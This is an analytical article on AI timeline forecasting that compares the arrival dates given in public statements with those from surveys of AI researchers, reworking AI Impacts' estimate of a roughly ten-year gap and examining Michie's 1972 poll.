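# Do public statements give earlier AI arrival dates than surveys, and why?

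## What are the two sources of AI arrival dates, and why compare them?

Some leaders of AI companies say publicly that AI will surpass humans by 2030. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports in *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030* that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, expects AI to beat humans at almost everything by 2027. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a large panel survey from that spring. The median expert's date for AI that outperforms strong professionals across non-physical work was 2050, assuming such AI arrives before 2100.

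Forecasts of when AI will arrive reach the public mainly through public statements and surveys, and the date seems to depend on which of the two it comes from. Both concern what researchers loosely call human-level AI, meaning AI that can do roughly what people can do. There is no agreed definition. Some forecasters have in mind a machine that can pass for a person in conversation, others a machine that does every task more cheaply than a worker, so a date means little without the wording that goes with it. Katja Grace, who has led four large surveys of AI researchers, argued in the *FAQ* on survey methods from AI Impacts, a research group that collects and studies such forecasts, that policy already rests on guesses of this kind, because anyone who decides whether to rush or regulate a technology is betting on what it will do.

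### Statements, survey answers and interviews

A public statement is a prediction that someone chose to make in a book, article, talk, post or press interview. Anyone may read it, and it carries the speaker's name. Other people then select among these predictions, as when a publisher decides whether a book is worth printing, an editor decides whether a remark is worth a headline, or a researcher collecting predictions years later decides whether a sentence counts as one. AI Impacts (2015) pointed out that many such predictions appear in books and articles meant to interest and surprise, and that few come from people whose job is to report on AI forecasts however distant the date.

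Nothing obliges the speaker to attach a probability or to define the thing predicted. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told the newspaper *Die Welt* in late 2025 that he would be "very surprised" if no models existed by 2030 that could do things people cannot. That is a date with some degree of confidence attached, but the reader has to guess what probability "very surprised" stands for, and also whether a model that does some things beyond people is thereby human-level. (A pocket calculator does some things beyond most people.)

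A survey answer is a prediction given in reply to a set question put to many people, usually anonymously. The organiser, not the forecaster, decides to seek the prediction. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues describe the 2023 round of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). They gathered the names of about 21,800 people who had published the year before at six leading AI venues, and found email addresses for 20,066 of them. They kept the invitation vague about the topic so that strong views on it would not decide who took part, and told recipients that the results would be anonymised. A pilot group offered $50 answered at a substantially higher rate than a group offered no payment, so the team offered everybody $50. They received 2,778 replies, from 15% of the working addresses.

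The survey's main question was about "high-level machine intelligence", defined as the point when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Half of the respondents who got this question estimated how many years it would be until the chance of reaching that point was 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half were given fixed numbers of years and estimated the probabilities. Grace and colleagues used both sets of answers to derive a 50% chance by 2047. Readers can't connect an answer with a name, so no respondent's reputation depends on one.

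The main strength of surveys is that they include people who would never have volunteered a date, but some of these people have barely thought about the matter. When the ESPAI team asked how much thought respondents had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, one answer option was "very little", which was explained as not being able to remember thinking about it. Grace and colleagues also caution that their respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting.

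Surveys don't remove choice altogether either. Five in six of the people the ESPAI team contacted did not reply. Other organisers choose their respondents. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a standing panel of 339 selected experts from industry, academia and policy who answer questions every month. This panel, LEAP, is the source of the 2050 date above. Some surveys are much looser. AI Impacts' *Guide to pages on AI timeline predictions* (2017) lists as surveys a blogger's poll of his readers and an informal poll of people at a conference.

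An interview answer lies somewhere between a public statement and a survey answer. As in a survey, the interviewee did not raise the subject, but the interviewer chose them, usually for being known or interesting, and the answer is published under their name. Press interviews, where a reporter words the question on the spot for one guest, belong with public statements for most purposes. A series of interviews that Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012 is harder to classify. He asked 37 people versions of the same question, requesting 10%, 50% and 90% dates for AI roughly as good as humans at science, mathematics, engineering and programming. AI Impacts counts the series among the surveys but describes it as "interview style", which seems fair. Its median 50% date was 2035, the earliest in AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015), which lists surveys from 1972 to 2023. This may be a sign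 that interviews resemble public statements, but it could equally reflect the people Kruel picked, about half of whom worked on artificial general intelligence (AGI), the attempt to build human-level AI directly, or the fact that his question left out much of what humans do.

### One belief, many dates

A person's median date is the year by which they think human-level AI has a 50% chance of having arrived. The same person can honestly give other dates in answer to other questions. Suppose a researcher gives human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2030, a 50% chance by 2045 and a 90% chance by 2090. She could say 2030 if asked how soon it might arrive, and 2090 if asked when she would be confident that it had. If a journalist prints 2030 and a survey records her median date, 2045, the two sources differ by fifteen years even though her beliefs have not changed.

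The same spread appears in real surveys. In the 2023 ESPAI, the 10% date was 2027, the same year Amodei named, and the 50% date was 2047. There is no reason to think Amodei meant a one-in-ten chance, but a reader who sees only "2027" in a headline and "2047" in a survey report cannot tell how much of the difference is disagreement. Some older surveys have the same problem. Their organisers asked when human-level AI would come without mentioning probability, and AI Impacts considers it unclear whether respondents had a 50% date in mind.

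A group's median date is the middle one when its members' dates are put in order. It is preferred to the ordinary average because a few people always give very late dates. Suppose five forecasters give the dates 2032, 2038, 2045, 2070 and 3026, the last from someone who thinks AI will take a thousand years. The average is 2242, which is far from all five dates. The median is 2045, and it would still be 2045 if the last forecaster changed 3026 to 2090.

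In practice the distortion can be far worse. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, tabulated the raw ESPAI answers from 2023. Among respondents who gave the number of years until a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence, the median answer was 20 years and the mean about 1,300. For a 90% chance, the median was 50 years and the mean 457,000. The second mean is so large because Grace and colleagues entered "never" as 100,000,000 years, and one such reply in about every 220 is enough to produce it.

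The 2047 figure comes from another method that limits the effect of huge answers. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each respondent's three answers to get that person's probability for every future year, then averaged the probabilities year by year. The average reaches 50% in 2047. A person who says "never" counts as zero in each year's average, but because 1,714 people answered the question, one zero can lower the average by no more than 0.06 percentage points. So 2047 is not strictly the middle of the respondents' dates, but it serves the same purpose, and people commonly quote it as the survey's median.

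Adamczewski would prefer that nobody reduce such results to a single year, and recommends quoting the 20% and 80% points of the distribution. This is good advice for reporting a survey, but it is harder to follow when comparing surveys with public statements, because most speakers name only one year.

### The gap and its possible causes

The gap between the two sources is the median date in a survey minus the median date in public statements by similar people, so it is positive when the survey date is later. In the mid-2010s, AI Impacts compared several surveys with a collection of public predictions and found that the survey medians were roughly a decade later. It called the comparison rough and non-rigorous, and the differences ranged from zero to about twenty years.

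The words "by similar people" matter in that definition because different groups give different dates. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* reports that the median date in public statements made since 2000 is 2033 for people working directly on AGI and 2051 for other AI researchers. Comparing statements by AGI researchers with a survey of AI researchers in general might therefore show an eighteen-year difference that came entirely from who was included, not from whether they spoke in public or answered a survey. The same objection applies to comparing Amodei's 2027 with the LEAP panel's 2050. Chief executives of AI companies are not a fair sample of the people on the panel, so the 23-year difference does not yet measure the gap.

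Three explanations could account for a gap that remains after a fair comparison. People who expect AI soon may be more inclined to talk about it, and publishers more inclined to print what they say, so the public record would over-represent early dates even if every speaker were sincere. Speakers may also adjust their predictions to gain something from a striking date, such as attention or investment. Or the two groups may be answering different questions, as the imagined researcher did when she gave a journalist her 10% date and a survey team her 50% date.

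### What depends on the answer

AI Impacts compared the two sources to measure the bias toward early dates in public statements. It reasoned that surveys largely escape this bias, so the difference between the sources would show how strong it is. This works only if the sources differ in no other way that affects the dates. AI Impacts wrote that it knew of no other reason to expect a difference in optimism, but this is a weak argument, and a difference in the questions asked would be such a reason.

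The estimate can help readers decide how much to adjust a named person's prediction. Adding a decade to Amodei's 2027 gives 2037, still thirteen years earlier than the LEAP median. But whether to add anything depends on which explanation is right. If speakers give earlier dates than they believe, their individual predictions need correcting. If people who expect AI early speak more, a speaker's date may be exactly what they believe, and the mistake would be to treat a collection of such dates as the opinion of the field. If the questions differ, the reader needs a way to translate between them, not a later date.

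Discounting the dates in public statements may also move readers away from the truth, because surveys may be less exposed to publicity and still be wrong. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored several groups of forecasters against eighteen months of AI progress and judged company leaders only a little too optimistic, since what they expected in six months took six to eighteen. AI experts had expected slower progress than occurred. These short-range forecasts do not settle who is right about 2027 or 2050, but they are a reason not to treat the survey date as correct by default.

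The comparison also helps researchers decide whether they can pool the two kinds of data. With a gap of ten years between them, the median of a mixed collection depends on how much of each kind it contains, and a single survey with thousands of respondents would outweigh a few hundred public statements. Pooling can also distort trends. Suppose the early part of a collection consists mostly of statements, typically placing human-level AI 25 years ahead, and the later part mostly of survey answers placing it 35 years ahead. A chart of the whole collection would show forecasters becoming more cautious by a decade, when only the source of the predictions had changed.

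## What did AI Impacts compare, and how large was the gap?

When AI Impacts first compared public statements with surveys, the two gave almost the same date. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2* (2014), notes for an online discussion of Nick Bostrom's book, puts the median date in public statements made since 2000 at "2040 or so" and the 50% date from a then-recent set of surveys of AI researchers at 2040. This was a little surprising, since one would expect public statements to lean early.

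A difference appeared only in a second step, when AI Impacts compared each survey with statements by the same type of person. The surveys then gave dates 0 to 23 years later than the statements. The estimate of a ten-year gap comes from this comparison, which is detailed in AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*.

### The collection of public statements

The statements come from the MIRI dataset, a collection of public predictions about AI commissioned by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI and then called the Singularity Institute. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter searched the literature from 1950 onwards and found 257 predictions. *AI timeline predictions* (2012), the post that introduced the data, counts as predictions even philosophical arguments that computers cannot think because they have no bodies. Only 95 of the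 257 gave even a rough date for human-level AI. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, classified 62 of these 95 as expert predictions and 33 as non-expert, and found that both groups predicted AI about equally far in the future.

This first version of the dataset could not be used to compare statements with surveys because it mixed the two. Armstrong and Sotala entered each survey as a single prediction, using the median respondent's date. A commenter on *AI timeline predictions* suggested separating predictions that people had volunteered in public from those they had been asked for. Kaj Sotala first tried this in 2013, in *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions*, but he used only one survey, from the early 1970s, and AI Impacts objected that most of the public statements he compared it with came from recent decades.

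AI Impacts then edited the dataset, reducing it from 95 predictions to 65. It removed survey results so that surveys would not appear on both sides of the comparison. It also removed duplicates, and predictions that the same person had repeated within ten years, so that frequent speakers would not count several times. Finally, it removed entries that did not seem to be about general AI and added a few predictions that the original search had missed.

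It also removed entries that the collectors had gathered in a biased way. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* describes two cases. In one, the inventor Ray Kurzweil had bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. The original collection listed Kurzweil's side of the bet as a prediction but left out Kapor's. Kapor's side was a reverse prediction, a statement that AI will not have arrived by some date, so it gave no arrival date to record.

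In the other case, someone had apparently asked a group of people whether AI would come within 70 years, much later or never. The collection recorded the "within 70 years" answers as estimates of 70 years and left out the rest. If the question had been about 40 years, the same group's answers would have been recorded as estimates of 40 years. Dates recorded this way depend mostly on the question and hardly at all on what the group believes.

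Although the edits cut the number of entries by a third, the median of the dates Armstrong had assigned stayed at 2030 and the mean moved only from 2040 to 2046.

### From a sentence to a year

Very few people in the collection gave a year with a 50% chance, so Armstrong had to convert their statements into dates. *AI timeline prediction data* (2012) lists his rules. He kept any year given with a 50% chance, took the midpoint of a range, and for phrases such as "within thirty years" read extracts of the source and made a judgement. He invited others to try their own rules on the same data.

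AI Impacts avoided midpoints, partly because they can mislead. Suppose that in 2010 one speaker says AI will come "in about 100 years" and another says "within about 100 years". They probably mean much the same thing, but the first phrase gives 2110, while the second, if treated as a range, has a midpoint of 2060.

AI Impacts recorded one or both of two years for each statement. The minimum probable year (minPY) is the earliest year at which the statement implies that AI is more likely than not. The maximum improbable year is the latest year at which it implies that AI is less likely than not. For the statement "AI will arrive in about 2045", both years are 2045. "AI will not be here by 2080" has a maximum improbable year of 2080 but no minPY, because the speaker might expect AI in 2090, in 2300 or never.

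The comparison with surveys uses only the minPY dates, so a speaker like Kapor, who says only that AI will not have arrived by 2029, is now in the dataset but still has no effect on the median used in the comparison. AI Impacts does not discuss this. The survey medians do not leave such people out in the same way, since a respondent who expects AI late can say so. The coding can also err in the other direction and make the gap look smaller than it is. For example, a person who says AI will obviously exist before the year 3000 gets a minPY of 3000, although they may expect it much sooner.

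The median minPY for the whole edited collection is 2037, seven years later than the median of Armstrong's dates. For statements made since 2000, the median is 2042, close to the figure in the 2014 notes.

### Why matching can uncover a gap

AI Impacts sorted the speakers by their apparent research areas and activities. Of those with statements since 2000, it classified 13 as AGI researchers, 16 as other AI researchers, six as futurists and six as "other". The medians for the first two groups were 18 years apart, so any overall median depends heavily on how many of each a sample contains.

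A made-up example shows how a difference in who is sampled can hide a gap. Suppose AGI researchers name 2030 in public and 2040 in surveys, while other AI researchers name 2050 in public and 2060 in surveys, so both groups give dates ten years later when surveyed. If half the public statements come from each group but all the survey respondents are AGI researchers, the average date is 2040 for both statements and surveys. The averages don't show the ten-year gap because the surveys included only the more optimistic group.

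Something like this seems to have happened in the real data. Several of the surveys took place at AGI conferences, and most people who attend those have already decided that human-level AI is worth working on. Sotala left these surveys out of *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions* because he considered their participants extremely self-selected. One of them, from a 2009 conference, had a median of 2040. That is two years earlier than the 2042 median for all public statements since 2000, but seven years later than the 2033 median for statements by AGI researchers.

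So matching is the right idea, but it replaces one comparison between fairly large samples with several between small ones, and it works only if people are labelled correctly. AI Impacts warns that categorising people is hard and that it looked only cursorily at who took part in the surveys.

### The surveys and the result

AI Impacts matched six surveys to public statements. Kruel's interviews, one of the six, have two rows in the table, one with the median for AGI researchers and one with the median for other AI researchers. Of the 37 people Kruel interviewed, 20 gave a full set of dates, according to AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews*.

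Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel (2011) report the 2009 conference survey in *How long until human-level AI?*. They surveyed 21 people at AGI-09, a conference for researchers trying to build general AI, and 17 said they were actively doing AI research. They asked about several milestones, from passing a third-grade school test to doing science worthy of a Nobel Prize. AI Impacts used the date for passing the Turing test. According to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, some participants asked what that meant, and the surveyors encouraged them to imagine an hour-long conversation, because a chatbot might get through five minutes by trickery.

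In *Machine Intelligence Survey*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2011) reported what they called an informal poll at a January 2011 conference on machine intelligence. The conference was held by the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research group at Oxford University, and 35 people replied to the poll. Half of them gave 2050 or earlier as the date by which AI had a 50% chance of arriving. According to AI Impacts' *FHI Winter Intelligence Survey*, a quarter of the answers were 2040 or earlier, and a quarter were 2080 or later.

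Three surveys drew on people who were, for the most part, further from the field.

- Bruce Klein, a futurist, asked online in 2007 when AI would surpass human-level intelligence. He received 888 answers from people whom AI Impacts' *Klein AGI Survey* can describe only as "friends". About half gave a date before 2050.
- The organisers of a 2006 conference called AI@50 polled participants on when computers would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey* has no figure for the number of respondents, many of whom were probably college students.
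- William Bainbridge reported in 2005 on 26 contributors to a series of reports on nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science. He had asked when the knowledge and computing power would exist to build machines functionally equivalent to the human brain. Few of the 26 worked in AI, according to AI Impacts' *Bainbridge Survey*.

The table below shows AI Impacts' results. Where a survey drew on two types of people, AI Impacts gave the medians of both types as a range and noted whether the survey median fell inside it, rather than calculating a difference.

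| Survey | Survey median | Median minPY of comparable speakers | Difference in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bainbridge | 2085 | 2062 (other) | +23 |
| Kruel's AI researchers | 2062 | 2051 (AI researchers) | +11 |
| AGI-09 | 2040 | 2033 (AGI researchers) | +7 |
| Kruel's AGI researchers | 2031 | 2033 (AGI researchers) | −2 |
| AI@50 | 2056 | 2051 (AI researchers) to 2062 (other) | in range |
| FHI 2011 | 2050 | 2033 (AGI researchers) to 2062 (other) | in range |
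| Klein | 2050 | 2030 (futurists) to 2062 (other) | in range |

The four differences with a number average 9.75 years, which agrees with AI Impacts' conclusion that the gap is "on the order of a decade".

AI Impacts has described the size of the gap inconsistently. In its 2014 notes, it wrote that surveys gave dates 0 to 23 years later than public statements, but in the current version of its table, one survey is two years earlier. On a short summary page, it gives both "roughly a decade" and a range of zero to two decades. On its page about publication bias, it puts the difference at less than a decade, "at a very rough estimate".

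However, AI Impacts acknowledged that it intended the result only as a ballpark figure and had not tried to control for most variables, such as when people made their predictions. The statements span more than a decade from 2000, while each survey records opinion at about one moment. AI Impacts had not checked whether AGI researchers gave earlier dates partly because they had made their statements earlier.

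### How much depends on one row

Bainbridge's survey accounts for 23 of the 39 years. The mean of the other three differences is 5.3 years. There are good grounds for leaving Bainbridge's survey out, because the match is poor. Its respondents included a division director at the National Science Foundation and someone from HP's laboratories. AI Impacts compared them with speakers it had classed as "other", meaning anybody who was not an AI researcher or a futurist, and the two groups have little else in common.

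AI Impacts gives inconsistent median dates for statements by "other" speakers. The Bainbridge row gives 2062, but elsewhere on the same page the median for "other" speakers since 2000 is 2101. The medians for AGI researchers (2033), AI researchers (2051) and futurists (2030) are the same in both places. Both figures for "other" speakers remain in the AI Impacts (2015) wiki copy, last updated in December 2020.

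AI Impacts does not explain the difference. It kept correcting the dataset, so it may have updated one figure and missed the other. The difference could also arise because the group has an even number of members. With six dates in order, the middle falls between the third and the fourth. A spreadsheet's median formula averages those two. Someone reading a graph of the cumulative share of speakers would instead take the date where the line reaches one half, which is the third. If the third date was 2062 and the fourth 2140, the spreadsheet would give 2101 and the graph 2062. This is a guess, but it shows that both figures could come from the same predictions.

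Measured against 2101, Bainbridge's 2085 is 16 years earlier than the statements instead of 23 years later. The four differences are then +11, −2, +7 and −16, and their mean is zero.

There may still have been a gap, because six people are too few to estimate a median precisely. If they were a random sample from some larger population, the range from their earliest date to their latest would miss that population's median about 3% of the time (1 in 32), and any narrower range would miss it more than 5% of the time. A single unusual entry can also distort the result a lot in so small a group. The original dataset included one from Armstrong himself, who predicted in 2007 that AI would arrive in 2207. He counted this as a non-expert prediction, and by 2012 he no longer stood by it.

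The sensible course is to drop the Bainbridge row, which leaves a mean of about five years from three comparisons.

The rows marked "in range" do little to make this estimate more certain, although AI Impacts counts them as surveys that came out roughly as expected. The FHI poll's 2050 is 17 years later than the AGI researchers' statements and 12 years earlier than those of "other" speakers, even using 2062 for the latter. The real difference could therefore be large in either direction, depending on the mix of people at the conference. In Klein's case, the survey median is also uncertain. AI Impacts lists it elsewhere as between 2030 and 2050, and the comparison uses 2050.

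AI Impacts recorded 2056, fifty years after the conference, as the median date for the AI@50 survey, but the true median is probably later. Of the respondents, 41% answered "more than 50 years" and another 41% answered "never". If the remaining 18% all gave earlier dates, the median falls about four-fifths of the way through the "more than 50 years" group. So 2056 is only a lower bound, and the true median could easily be later than 2062, which would make this survey's date later than that of the statements. However, simulating "every aspect" of human intelligence is a demanding standard, and some respondents may have taken it to include consciousness. A late answer to that question would not show that the same people were more cautious in a survey than in public.

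### The surveys left out

AI Impacts compared only some of the surveys it knew about. In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked four groups when machines would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Their results were already in the 2014 notes and are in AI Impacts' own list of surveys, but they are missing from the matching table.

The omission makes a difference because two of the four groups consisted almost entirely of AI researchers outside AGI, the group for which AI Impacts had the most statements. The 29 respondents from a list of the top 100 AI researchers had a median of 2050 in Müller and Bostrom's published results, one year *earlier* than the 2051 median in statements by AI researchers. (AI Impacts lists this group's median as 2040, which is the figure for all four groups combined.) The 26 respondents from the Greek Association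 for Artificial Intelligence also had a median of 2050. A third group, 72 people at a 2012 conference on AGI and its impacts, had a median of 2040, which is seven years later than the AGI researchers' statements. (Some of them came for the impacts part of the conference, so the match is not exact.)

The fourth group was a mixture of philosophers, AI researchers and academics from neighbouring fields who met at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI. Its median of 2048 is just before the range of 2051 to 2062 that AI Impacts used for a similar mixture, so by this method the group also gave earlier dates than comparable people who made public statements.

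The next table shows the mean difference with and without the three groups that can be matched to a single type of speaker.

| Treatment of Bainbridge's survey | Mean of AI Impacts' differences | Mean with three more surveys |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with 2062, as in AI Impacts' table | 9.75 | 6.3 |
| Left out | 5.3 | 3.5 |
| Compared with 2101 | 0 | 0.7 |

With the extra surveys included, the gap is about six years under the most favourable treatment and three and a half under the one that seems best justified. These averages are crude because they give a group of 21 people the same weight as a group of 72, and because Müller and Bostrom's question may have set a lower bar than some speakers had in mind, which would make the survey dates earlier. But they are no cruder than the original estimate. The gap reaches a decade only if the Bainbridge row keeps its original form and surveys that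 AI Impacts had already listed are left out.

### Interviews on both sides

A more basic problem is that the column of public statements also includes Kruel's interviews. AI Impacts removed the survey results from the dataset but kept the interviews, explaining that they fall somewhere between statements and surveys. It does not say what share of the statements they make up.

According to AI Impacts' page on the interviews, the MIRI dataset contains 27 of Kruel's interviewees: the 20 who gave full sets of dates and seven more whose answers had enough detail to code. AI Impacts classes 10 of them as AGI researchers, 13 as other AI researchers, one as a futurist and three as none of these. The interviews all date from after 2000, so they can be compared with the totals for that period.

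| Type of speaker | Speakers since 2000 | Kruel interviewees in the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 13 | 10 |
| Other AI researchers | 16 | 13 |
| Futurists | 6 | 1 |
| Other | 6 | 3 |
| All | 41 | 27 |

Up to two-thirds of the "public statements" since 2000 were therefore answers to a question from Kruel. Among AI and AGI researchers, the groups with the most usable figures in the table, the share may be as high as 23 out of 29. The exact number could be a little lower, because AI Impacts published the two sets of counts about five months apart and kept editing the dataset. Some of the other speakers may also have been answering a journalist or interviewer, which would raise the share of statements that were answers to a question.

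The overlap makes the two Kruel rows very hard to interpret. In the row for AI researchers, the survey median is 2062 and the statement median is 2051, but as many as 13 of the 16 people behind the statement median were Kruel's own interviewees. The 11-year gap may come from as few as three additional speakers, or from interviewees whose partial answers AI Impacts could code but did not count as full ones. Given the overlap, it cannot mean that AI researchers say one thing in public and another to Kruel. In the row for AGI researchers, the same procedure produced a statement median two years later than the survey median.

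In the AGI-09 row, too, most of the public statements may come from people Kruel had approached, rather than from AGI researchers who volunteered their predictions. The seven-year difference could then reflect whom Baum and colleagues surveyed at the conference and whom Kruel chose to interview, or it could arise because one survey asked about the Turing test and the other about science, mathematics, engineering and programming.

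Kruel's interviews could reasonably count as public statements or as survey answers, but not as both. If they count as public statements, both Kruel rows have to come out of AI Impacts' table, and the only numerical differences left are AGI-09's +7 and the unreliable one for Bainbridge. If they count as survey answers, they have to come out of the statements, which could leave as few as three AGI researchers and three other AI researchers who had named a date since 2000 without Kruel asking.

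## Were early AI researchers as optimistic as their famous predictions?

The first AI researchers have a reputation for wild optimism, which rests mostly on a few remarks by a few prominent people. Donald Michie's 1972 poll gives some idea of whether their colleagues agreed. It is also a second test of the gap between public statements and surveys, and it avoids the worst problem with AI Impacts' comparison, because nobody has counted its respondents among the people making public statements.

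### What Michie asked

Michie directed the machine intelligence department at Edinburgh University. In June 1972 he and nine others, most of them AI researchers, met at the Villa Serbelloni on Lake Como to discuss the social implications of their work. *The ‘artificial intelligentsia’ and its discontents* (Powell, 2023) describes the questionnaire Michie gave the group, which survives in the Rockefeller Foundation's archives. It asked participants to estimate, on a scale from five to fifty years, when machines with "intelligence approximating that of adult humans" would arrive. They filled in the questionnaire on the first day and again on the last.

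Michie then put the same questions to a larger group. Powell's account leaves little doubt that Michie ran this poll himself, though AI Impacts was unsure. *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (Michie, 1973) describes the group as 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to machine intelligence. Its chart shows their estimates of how many years away a "computing system exhibiting intelligence at adult human level" was. Michie does not seem to have asked how confident they were.

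Sixty-three people answered the question about timing. *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions* gives the counts.

| Answer | Year implied | Respondents | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1977 | 0 | 0% |
| 10 years | 1982 | 1 | 2% |
| 20 years | 1992 | 16 | 25% |
| 50 years | 2022 | 20 | 32% |
| More than 50 years | after 2022 | 26 | 41% |

Nearly three-quarters of the 63 participants chose one of the two latest answers, while 17 said twenty years or less. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* therefore overstates the result when it says that almost all participants expected a wait of over twenty years. The participants did not dismiss the technology, though. Most thought that success would enhance human culture, and about half of those who answered a question about machines taking over human affairs saw more than a negligible risk.

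The median answer is 50 years, but this figure is imprecise because respondents could not choose 30 or 40. Of the 63 answers, the lowest 17 were for 20 years or less and the next 20 were for 50, so the middle answer, the 32nd, was 50. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, suggested that some respondents might have said 35 years if that had been an option, and rounded up to 50.

Others may have read "50 years" as "within 50 years". *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reports the results this way, with about a third of respondents expecting human-level AI in 20 to 50 years. The median could then be anywhere in that range. If the 20 people were spread evenly across it, the median would be about 42 years, or 2014. Whatever those 20 people meant, 41% of respondents expected to wait more than 50 years, as the last row of the table shows.

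### What the famous researchers said

AI Impacts' edited version of the MIRI dataset contains six public statements from before 1980. According to AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions*, all six speakers expected human-level AI in less than the whole dataset's median of 30 years.

Muehlhauser attributes five of the dataset's predictions to the earliest AI scientists, writing before 1971. He also tracked down the original texts of many early predictions, including these:

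- Herbert Simon wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do".
- I. J. Good, a mathematician and cryptologist, guessed in 1962 that by 1978 machines would be designing better machines and taking over the hardest problems of science. In 1970 he expected a machine far beyond any human intellect in about 1994, give or take ten years.
- Marvin Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

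Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because the same passage says people would keep a comparative advantage in many jobs, such as those involving rough physical surroundings or dealing with others face to face. But comparative advantage depends on relative productivity, so people can have one even when machines can do every job. Simon's qualification therefore mostly concerns who would be employed to do what, and his technical prediction still looks like one of human-level AI.

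The most extreme well-known prediction is probably not genuine. In 1970 the journalist Brad Darrach quoted Minsky in *Life* magazine as expecting a machine with average human intelligence "in from three to eight years". Minsky denied saying it, and other researchers accused Darrach of inventing quotations. The article also gets Alan Turing's first name wrong, calling him "Ronald".

Not every early speaker named a near date. Armstrong and Sotala note that Turing predicted in 1950 that machines would pass his test 30% of the time by 2000. That is a fifty-year forecast, although of something short of full human-level AI. It cannot be among the six statements, which all have shorter horizons.

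### Could the difference be chance?

AI Impacts calculated how likely all six early statements were to fall below the dataset's median by luck. If early speakers were no different from later ones, each statement would have a one-in-two chance of falling below the median, so the chance that all six would is 0.5^6, or about 1.6%.

The calculation assumes that the six people reached their views independently. They probably did not, because the field was small and its leaders knew one another. Minsky said in 1961 that he believed Simon and his colleagues shared his optimism. If the speakers influenced one another, their six early dates are weaker evidence than six independent ones.

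The calculation also compares early statements with later ones and leaves out Michie's respondents. A similar calculation can include them. Of the 63 respondents, 37 (59%) answered fifty years or less. If the six speakers had held the same range of views, the chance that none of them would name a date more than fifty years away would be 0.59 to the sixth power, or about 4%. This second calculation does not depend on the missing options, but it still treats the speakers as independent.

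A harder problem is that the dataset could only include early speakers who named a date. Michie's questionnaire had a box for people who thought human-level AI was very far off, but in public such people tended to say so without giving a year, so their remarks could not be included. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that the prospect of machines becoming smarter than people was "a long way in the future". Firschein, Fischler and colleagues (1973), in *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society*, called machines "still remote" from the complexity of human thought. Michie was also cautious in the article that reported his poll, where he gave no date of his own and left the time needed to reach near-human performance as "a topic for separate consideration".

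The gap looks large. All six statements give dates less than 30 years away, so the gap is more than 20 years if the survey median is 50, and more than 12 if it is 42. But Michie's respondents may not have been similar enough to the speakers for a fair comparison. Simon and Minsky were founders of the field, while some of the respondents only worked close to it. In statements since 2000, the predictions of AGI researchers and other AI researchers differ by 18 years. A similar difference in 1972 could account for much of the gap.

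### Armstrong and Sotala's comparison

*Self-assessment in expert AI predictions*, a short post by Sotala that Armstrong published on his behalf, compares the 63 answers to Michie's survey with the rest of the MIRI dataset. Michie's was the only survey Sotala used. The public predictions could be for any number of years, so he sorted them into Michie's five categories, counting anything from 15 to 35 years as 20 and anything from 35 to 50 as 50. Michie's respondents still gave clearly later dates.

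This way of sorting is fair if respondents chose the nearest option, but it exaggerates the difference if they read "50 years" as "within 50 years". In that case, a respondent who expected to wait 30 years would have chosen 50, while Sotala would have put a public prediction of 30 years under 20. He presented the result cautiously, as a single data point that made the idea worth taking seriously.

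AI Impacts objected that most of the statements came from recent decades, and so from very different circumstances. This is a reasonable criticism of the method, but it does not explain the result. AI Impacts also noted that very early statements were, if anything, more optimistic than later ones, so using only statements from Michie's time would have made the difference larger. It would also have left very few statements to compare.

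The contrast is easy to miss in the 2012 paper because Armstrong and Sotala entered each survey as one prediction. Adding Michie's poll to the six early statements as a single prediction of 50 years gives seven entries, and the median is the fourth, which is below 30 years. Adding all 63 answers separately gives 69 entries, and the median is the 35th. At most 23 entries are then below 30 years (the six statements and the 17 earliest answers), so the 35th is an answer of 50 years. The poll's 63 answers counted as two predictions in the version of the dataset that Armstrong and Sotala had because, according to Grace, someone had also entered the poll under the names of two researchers who had reprinted the results.

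Counting each survey answer separately also has a drawback, because the survey then outweighs the public statements. But counting the whole survey as one prediction helped to support the popular saying that AI is always about twenty years away. Armstrong and Sotala found that predictions of 15 to 25 years were the most common and took this as evidence for the saying, although only a quarter of Michie's respondents chose twenty years in 1972.

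### A few loud voices, or the whole field?

Grace concluded that AI researchers soon reached something like modern views. In the unedited dataset, Michie's respondents outnumbered the other people with predictions from before 1980 by 63 to 11, so she argued that if the two groups disagreed, the 11 were the outliers. Michie's respondents also gave a longer median time than almost all the surveys she knew of from the following four decades, which typically gave 30 to 40 years.

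This is mostly convincing for 1972, but "outliers" is too strong a word for the famous optimists. A sizeable minority of respondents, 27%, expected human-level AI within twenty years, a timeline about as short as Simon's in 1960.

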